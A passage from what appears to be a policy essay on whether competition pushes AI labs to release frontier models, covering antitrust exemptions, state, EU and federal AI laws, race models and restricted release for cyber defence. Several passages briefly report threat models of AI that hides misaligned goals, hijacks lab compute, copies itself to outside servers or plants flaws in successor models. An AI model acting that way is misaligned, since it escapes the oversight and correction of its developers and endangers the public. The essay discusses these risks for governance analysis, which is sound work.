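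Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. He requested a waiver for certain safety conversations, which is different from permission to agree on what to sell. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption could cover an agreement on development, and perhaps one on release.

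The case for an antitrust exemption is that labs may need an agreement to escape a race none of them wants, and that the law punishes them for making one. Felstead agrees that a pause by one lab would achieve little, and that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety. But he favors a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption for AI labs, with conditions that prevent them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

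The Trump administration's complaint about "moat-digging" (a moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company) fits some exemptions better than others. An exemption that let the labs agree only to withhold their own models would leave outsiders free to catch up with the labs' public models and take their customers, which is nearly the opposite of a moat. Still, a pact on release would let the labs stop competing with one another on quality, and would give weaker developers less to distill. The complaint would be much stronger if the labs also wanted a say over which models newcomers may sell.

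FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the labs' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, because a lab that wants everyone to slow down could accept either a law or an agreement. But a law requiring all labs to slow down would make the exemption mostly unnecessary, so it is fair to ask which one a lab would settle for. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let companies this powerful collaborate free of antitrust law.

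David Sacks, the Trump adviser who challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, is right about the law, because a lab that slows down alone needs no antitrust exemption. Anthropic slowed down alone in November when it delayed pretraining. His argument works better for withholding than for slowing development, because a lab with a lead can withhold a model for a while without losing much, but it gives up the lead if it stops improving its models. A lab that withholds a model for longer on its own must accept losses that an agreement is meant to prevent.

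The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about rival firms that agree to slow or coordinate "the rollout of new capabilities", which comes close to a pact on release. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. Several thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. At least one wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously and gives no figures for the balance of opinion, so the answers show the range of expert views better than how common each one is.

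Other critics think the labs can cooperate without an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and points to several existing legal routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. These routes could plausibly cover sharing test results or agreeing on how to run a test, but it is less clear that any of them would protect labs that agreed to keep a finished model from customers.

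### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a much narrower exemption, which would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate defenses without fear of antitrust suits. The risks it covers include theft and distillation of American models by foreign adversaries, attacks on frontier AI systems, AI-enabled biological and cyber threats, and loss of control over advanced AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Google supports the bill, and so do Schnabel and Crane (2026) in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

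The senators' summary of the bill does not mention slower development or withheld releases. It says the bill would still prohibit price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to genuine security threats. Labs could perhaps argue that jointly holding back one model that had escaped its developer's control was a coordinated response to a covered risk. A court would probably reject the argument that withholding any frontier model protects it from distillation, because accepting it would turn a narrow exemption into a general one.

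Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time the subscribers sued in September.

### Guidance from the agencies

Guidance would be easier to get than an exemption, but it would protect labs less. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and asked which topics, technologies and business models needed guidance. Felstead reports that several commenters asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*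 (2026) asked its experts what the guidelines should contain.

Felstead wants new guidelines on when the agencies would judge a joint pause by the rule of reason. Labs could also ask about a specific plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department answers such requests with business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. A lab would have to describe the proposed pact in detail and might get a refusal. But Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

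Even a favorable letter would not prevent all lawsuits against the labs, because state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement decisions and customers can sue on their own, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* did. A court might give weight to the agencies' view but could still find the agreement illegal. If Amodei's waiver came only from the agencies, the labs could still face these suits.

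Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Labs that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The same reasoning applies to a law requiring labs to delay a release.

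## Laws on release and on internal use

A government can require every lab to withhold a model without the legal risk that labs would face if they agreed to do so themselves. Few AI laws do this. Most impose duties when a lab sells a model, when it uses one internally, or both, which changes how attractive release is compared with internal use.

### Three kinds of rule

In the worked example with $g=2$, a lab whose rival sells a comparable model earns 4 by releasing its own and 3 by keeping it internal, so it releases. If a law imposes a fine of more than 2 on any lab that releases such a model, neither lab releases, and each earns 5 instead of 4. They don't have to trust each other, because each knows the other faces the same fine. A law that only delays releases has the same effect until the delay ends.

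The law has to bind both labs. If it binds only one, that lab earns 3 while its rival earns 7. Anthropic was in roughly this position in June 2026, when a government order led it to switch off Fable 5 for 18 days while OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. Florida is seeking a court order that could handicap OpenAI in a similar way. The order would bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

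A law can also make release more expensive without forbidding it, for example by requiring tests before a lab sells a model. Suppose the tests cost 1.5. Releasing the model then earns 2.5, while keeping it internal still earns 3, so the lab keeps it internal. A cost that applies only to release has the same effect as an equal rise in $g$. A safety law can therefore encourage withholding even if its sponsors didn't intend it to.

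If the law requires the same tests before internal use, both options cost 1.5 more and the lab releases again.

| Law | Release | Keep internal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Release |
| Ban on release for every lab | Forbidden | 5 | Keep internal |
| Cost of 1.5 on release only | 2.5 | 3 | Keep internal |
| Cost of 1.5 on release and on internal use | 2.5 | 1.5 | Release |

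A law that limits what a lab may do with an internal model goes further because it directly lowers $g$. If $g$ falls from 2 to 1, the lab earns only 2 by keeping the model internal, compared with 4 by releasing it.

The effect of a release law depends on how much it burdens the lab. A duty to publish a report adds little work for a lab that already publishes similar system cards, but months of required testing, or liability for what customers do with the model, could change whether the lab releases it.

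### What the existing laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. The EU regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act, and labs can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

| Law | In force | On release | For internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Public transparency report | Risk framework, quarterly confidential summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
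| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public transparency report | The same, plus registration of the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Detailed model report to regulators | High-level framework, incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview would therefore count. Use by a lab's own staff does not, so a lab that keeps a model internal never has to publish a transparency report on it.

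The largest developers have other duties that do cover internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists. A developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it deploys a model or uses one "extensively internally", and it must send the state a confidential summary of the internal risks every quarter. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

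SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore burden release somewhat more than internal use. They require public reports only for release, while their rules on risk management also apply to internal use. Neither law lets the state block a release. The extra burden is too small to make a lab keep a model for internal use, and the penalties are also small. Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, though a lab would also want to avoid the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

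The EU rules are harder to classify. The act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", but its provisions on general-purpose models refer only to placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, narrows this gap by counting a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most models that labs use internally for real work.

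But the same recital exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could claim the exemption for a model that only proves theorems, but would have a weaker case for one that writes code for the lab's next product.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues read all three sets of rules as requiring reports on the risks of internal use. But Kwon and Casper find that the European code requires a detailed report on a model only when a lab places it on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators mainly get the lab's general framework. To that extent, the EU rules make release more burdensome than internal use. The act also lets the European Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, while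 neither state law includes a power to block releases. A fine under the act of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a framework under which companies can choose to give the government early access to their models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Labs have sometimes held models back without a legal duty to do so. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after that announcement.

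### Which of the gaps remain

Kwon and Casper's analysis describes the rules as of January 2026 and finds three gaps in how they cover internal use.

One gap in scope is that neither state law defines "extensively", so a lab could describe months of internal use as testing, or divide the work among several models and claim that it used none of them extensively. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would close this gap by covering any decision to use a model internally (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

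Another gap is that assessments describe a model at one moment, while a lab can keep changing an internal model. Customers want a stable product, but a lab's own staff may use a model that the lab retrains every week. Quarterly summaries only partly close this gap, because if models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 between summaries. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the lab decides what counts as material, so it can make a long series of small improvements without reassessing the model.

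The third gap is that regulators know much less than the labs do. The state laws require summaries, not the underlying test results, and give regulators no independent way to check the summaries. The RAISE Act's register will show New York which companies build frontier models, but not which models they keep for internal use. Regulators can demand documents under other laws, but they first need to know that something has happened. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) after the companies had disclosed several of them.

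Outside checks have started to narrow this gap. Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires third-party evaluation, and CSIS contrasts this with the optional approach in California and New York. In September, California set up systems to certify independent evaluators and register auditors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. An auditor with good access could find a model that a lab's summary left out. Until such audits are routine, regulators depend heavily on employees who speak up. Of the two state laws that Kwon and Casper studied, only California's protects these employees.

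Labs' own policies are not a reliable substitute for law. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, one developer said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for external deployment. OpenAI replied that models with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models yet. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had rated Astra, then unreleased, a critical cybersecurity risk.

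Two proposals would standardize what labs disclose. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose an internal model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and who is responsible for decisions about it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, with a new report whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. Regulators can use a confidential report without rivals learning anything from it, but a public report also lets rivals see how large the lab's lead is. This could reassure a rival that fears it is far behind, or prompt a rival to release sooner if it learns that it is ahead.

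### Proposals to block releases

Dario Amodei called for a much stronger law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which compares frontier models to airplanes that a regulator can ground. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only if it judged the danger from those risks unacceptable. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator stop a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

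The fuller framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay also covers internal models, though less strictly. Developers would publish a risk report every six months on all the models they sell and any "substantially riskier" ones they use internally. If a developer failed to report properly, or an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models. The framework suggests the agency might have to go to court for this, to prevent political abuse.

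Release competition would help a regulator enforce rules on internal use. The regulator could punish violations by banning further releases, which would hurt a lab that has to keep up with its rivals' public models but would hardly hurt one that had no need to release anything.

If a model is dangerous because it can speed up AI research, it is odd to block only its release, since the lab that built it is the company best placed to use it that way. Blocking the release would keep the model from rivals but let the lab keep using it, which is what a lab would want if it were withholding the model for its own research.

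In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed unsafe models to be blocked, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills that month. By early December there were three serious bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three overrides stronger state laws.

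Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would bind all labs at once, but it would also widen the gap between their internal and public models if they could use new models internally while they waited. A three-month wait would put a lab's internal model a further three months ahead of its public one.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, but willful violations would also be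 crimes. Outside verifiers would have to assess the largest developers' internal use as well as their releases. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on internal use. Its three House sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before any internal or external deployment, so a lab could not avoid the tests by keeping a model to itself. The government could also limit how fast labs improve their models and require human oversight of their research. In the worked example, these limits would reduce $g$, and a lab with less to gain from internal use has more reason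 to sell. The bill would also make developers liable for some unintended harm their models cause, which could give labs less reason to sell if most of that harm came from models in customers' hands.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If METR's trend continues, time horizons will have doubled five times by the end of those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

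Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is not enough to pass a strong law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Londono expects that any bill will also have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. A law that blocks releases is possible in 2027, but it probably needs the president's support.

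### Developers abroad and open weights

A national law would also bind a strong American lab, such as Meta, that might stay outside a voluntary pact, but developers abroad are harder to reach. Congress can regulate what foreign companies sell in the United States, but not what a Chinese company sells in Brazil. Suppose American labs are four months ahead of open-weight models. If every American lab had to wait 90 days before each release, their public models would still be about a month ahead. A six-month wait would put them two months behind, and customers could download a better model than any American lab was allowed to sell. The labs would then lose sales, and the wait would do little to prevent misuse. A law requiring a short delay could therefore stay in force for years, but a long delay would be hard to maintain unless other countries joined it or the American lead grew.

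A law that cuts off customers abroad may also create more outsiders. After the June order briefly cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5, the British government began to study how losing access to American models would harm the country. Kahn reports that the episode strengthened calls for Britain to build its own AI capabilities, for which the government has a £500 million fund.

Restrictions on open-weight models could make joint withholding somewhat easier to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). American businesses and the American companies that run open models for them would mostly obey a ban, so the closed labs would lose fewer customers at home while withholding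 their own models.

Such a ban would do more to protect the labs' revenue than to protect the public. Criminals could still download the models, customers elsewhere could still buy them, and no government can recall weights that people already have. The ban would also harm science. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

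A law aimed at the leading labs could also miss these outsiders. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but Moonshot seems to have come close to GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing power. A lower threshold would cover more followers, but also many developers whose models are not dangerous.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" through rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily comply. He compares a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He argues that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers faced no such delay.

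Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Its framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Kahn adds that regulation need not end competition, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. This is true, but frontier labs, unlike restaurants, have to spend billions of dollars before they can compete.

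The thresholds exempt small companies, which answers much of Sacks's charge. But the exemption doesn't show that the leading labs would be worse off. In the worked example, a ban on release raises each lab's earnings, so a lab could support a ban for profit, even one that exempted every small competitor.

A lab's position on rules for internal use is a better test of its motives, because those rules limit the research advantage it would gain from withholding a model. Anthropic does reasonably well on this test. It would include riskier internal models in its public reports, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period before labs use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties for non-compliance, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. The accusation of regulatory capture is more convincing when closed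 labs ask for limits on open-weight models, because those limits would restrict the competitors most likely to end joint withholding.

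## Whether the public is safer when competition forces release

Laws that would require outside tests of internal models are still mostly proposals. Until they pass, release competition is one of the few pressures on labs to release strong models. It might make the public safer by showing people what models can do, letting them use the models, and preventing one company from having abilities that nobody else has. But it may also lead labs to test less, and criminals can buy the models too.

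### What the public gains from release

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) imagines a lab that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the lab to keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger models. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that has goals its makers did not intend and that they wrongly believe is safe.

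If a lab released its model, customers would find failures that a small team missed, and outside researchers could study the model. Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals for openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the lab's safety arguments and looking for misaligned behavior. But customers are worse at finding failures that a model hides, because an AI concealing its goals could behave as well for them as for its makers.

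Kokotajlo wants labs to publish their best internal test scores and their case for each model's safety. He also wants them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, but he does not ask them to sell everything they have. Release competition provides little of this disclosure or access, because a lab can match its rivals' models without explaining anything or revealing what it is keeping back.

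People who want to make AI safer could also use released models in their work. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post, expects groups outside the labs to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labor for safety research, auditing and similar work. Its guess is that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. To show why this could matter, it uses a forecasting model in which the best AI of February 2029 multiplies the pace of software research by 84, while one from three months earlier multiplies it by only 9. The post says these figures probably overstate the gap, because outside groups do much besides software research. Still, if progress accelerates, the same delay leaves public models further behind each year.

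The third benefit is that release makes it harder for an AI's makers to seize power, because other companies and public agencies would have similar AI. Kokotajlo warns that even if a secret AI did exactly what its makers wanted, they could use it to take over the US government. One commenter on his post doubted that openness would help much, because power would go to whoever sets the strongest AI's goals, and telling the government might hand that power to the president.

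Release competition is also weakest when this danger is greatest, because a lab far ahead of its rivals can match everything they sell and still withhold its best models.

### Whether openness speeds up rivals

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would cause an intense race, which a developer that cut corners on safety might win. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to find out about a secret project, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not know about it.

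Another commenter objected that American companies probably spy on one another less than the Soviet Union did, so disclosure could still help a lab's rivals a lot by showing them which research directions work, helping them raise money and letting them distill the models. A reply in the same thread pointed out that this matters for safety mainly if a leader with a longer lead would spend more on safety. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining suggests that a lab will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety, but a six-week delay is weak evidence of what it would do with a year's lead.

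*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which sharing findings with rivals slows the race. Labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so a lab that speeds up takes on the full risk it adds instead of a share of it. The labs then slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly.

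Selling a model has much less of this effect, because customers get the model's answers while the lab keeps its methods. Distillation reveals only part of what a rival would need. The result therefore supports sharing research much more than selling models. Gan adds that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

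### Less testing and more misuse

A lab that expects its rival to release soon has a reason to cut its tests short. Choi and colleagues showed how this can become a race to the bottom, though they also found cases in which firms wait too long. Labs' behavior in 2026 was also mixed. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though British government testers had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

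Release also gives dangerous abilities to anyone who can pay, but the first release causes most of the harm. A lab that only matches a model already on sale adds little further harm, unless its filters are weaker. Competition is more dangerous before the first release, when each lab is hurrying to beat the others.

Fear of a catastrophe may not slow AI labs down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a game in which players deploy AGI as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to deploy anyway, a lab that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe and also loses the race.

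### More labs, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competing firms affects the tradeoff between speed and safety. Each firm divides limited resources between the two. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth a great deal to it. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

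If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Some made-up numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm, that a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and that AGI causes one with probability 60%. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect

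$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2,$$

so a firm without rivals would not build AGI. Now suppose that three rivals will build it regardless. A firm that drops out gets −6, because the catastrophe would hurt it too. If it stays in, has a one-in-four chance of winning and does not change the risk, it gets $0.4 \times 10/4 - 6 = -5$. It races, although it would prefer that nobody did.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, this could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while pushing to build it. Firms in this position may also want regulation for their own benefit, because rules that apply to every firm reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

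In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the best policy depends on how many firms compete. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, so a cap on computing power could make AGI less safe. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms. The paper finds that consolidation, resource rules, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some environments.

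The Harris School of Public Policy reports that if one company convincingly commits to a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. This view of restraint by one firm is more hopeful than Gan's. In Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to a small slowdown by one lab and only partly match a large one.

Gan also puts numbers on the race, from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field:

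| Case | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the reward for being first at a level where three labs would choose that speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. Going slower also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Otherwise, it just prolongs exposure to the risk. Even good safety research may not end a race. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

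Economists disagree about whether each additional lab increases the danger. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The case for one lab instead of two is therefore stronger than the case for three instead of four.

But consolidation would also weaken release competition. A single lab would have no rivals to race or match and could keep every model to itself, which is the situation Kokotajlo fears. A cautious public lab seems better in this respect, provided it shares its models.

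These formal models describe the race to build AGI, in which a lab can compete without selling anything. In Gan's model, the labs' payoffs do not include revenue from customers. Most of the danger in these models would remain if all the labs withheld their best AI systems, so release competition does not account for all of it. The harms specific to release competition are shorter testing and wider misuse.

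### Giving defenders a head start

Restricted release is an option between withholding a model and releasing it publicly. Delaney and Acharya call the time before a public release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms can fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Landolt and colleagues report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that Mozilla used Mythos Preview in this way to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

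They model how long such a head start should last. The lab gives defenders its new model at once and chooses how many rounds to wait before everyone else, including attackers, gets it. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step per round and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it uses.

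Landolt and colleagues assume that a ninth of users install a patch in each seven-day round after it ships. They base this on industry data showing that a software flaw takes about 63 days, or nine rounds, to fix on average.

Nobody has directly measured how often these models succeed at writing exploits or patches. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from benchmark results and system cards. The estimated chance of writing a working exploit in a given week was 14% with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%.

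A step that succeeds with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ rounds on average. Adding up the steps, and ignoring exploits that start from a shipped patch, gives these averages for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Everyone | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Defenders only | 10.2 | 11.7 |

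If everyone gets the model at once, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships, which is worse than if nobody had the model. If only defenders have it, the patch ships on average about a week and a half before the exploit is ready, though in many cases the exploit is still ready first.

To allow for the panel's uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four model upgrades. Giving defenders a head start was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade. The share was 95% for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the largest jump in offensive ability. For that upgrade, the median head start was 12 rounds, and attacks fell by 23% on average compared with a public release. With two flaws to fix at once, the best head start was 24 rounds, or 168 days.

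The conclusion that defenders should go first is more reliable than the number of weeks in their head start. A higher cost of delay shortens the best head start, and public data do not show that cost, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value at which the lab faces a real trade-off. They also assume that the lab cares about harm to defenders as well as its own costs, which may be too generous to a company that is losing customers. GPT-5.1 plays all five experts, so they may share the same errors, and the real uncertainty could be larger.

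Rival labs could shorten defenders' head start, a possibility Landolt and colleagues leave to future work. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 had been as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview, defenders would have had a head start of about two rounds instead of 12.

A head start also helps defenders less when they have no quick fix comparable to a software patch. Defenses against a new biological weapon could take years to develop and distribute, and no lab with close rivals could hold a model back for that long.

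Restricted release is expensive if it covers a whole model. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison, argues that nobody is building $100 billion data centers to serve the 100 or so companies that the US government might approve. Restricted release also lets a lab or a government choose who benefits. *Model access for third-parties* notes that in late June 2026 almost none of the outside safety groups it lists had access to the most powerful models. Restricted release therefore makes more sense for a few months, or for a narrow set of abilities, than as a permanent way to handle frontier models.

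### Weakened models and harm inside the lab

Release is less informative when a lab sells a weakened model and its own staff use the full one, because filters can hide the abilities that safety researchers most need to study. In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, several researchers said that Fable 5's filters had blocked some of their work. One commenter said that Apollo, which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, had no access to a version of Fable 5 without the filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote that always having to work under Fable's filters would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

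Labs can make exceptions for evaluators. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without filters before the model's release. But this access depends on the lab's goodwill or on regulation, since a rival's release doesn't pressure a lab to give evaluators more than it sells to customers.

A model can also do harm before the lab releases it. Willison (2026) lists accidental cyberattacks in July by OpenAI and Anthropic models that were being tested. Delaney and Acharya warn that an untrustworthy internal model could hijack the company's computing power, copy itself to outside servers or pass subtle flaws on to its successors. Saboteurs could cause similar problems by tampering with a model during training.

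Releasing the model later does not undo such harm, and the lab will probably keep using the model internally. Competition could increase the risk if a rushed lab skips tests before letting its own staff use a model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a check on this risk. The review took place more than a month before Anthropic announced the model.
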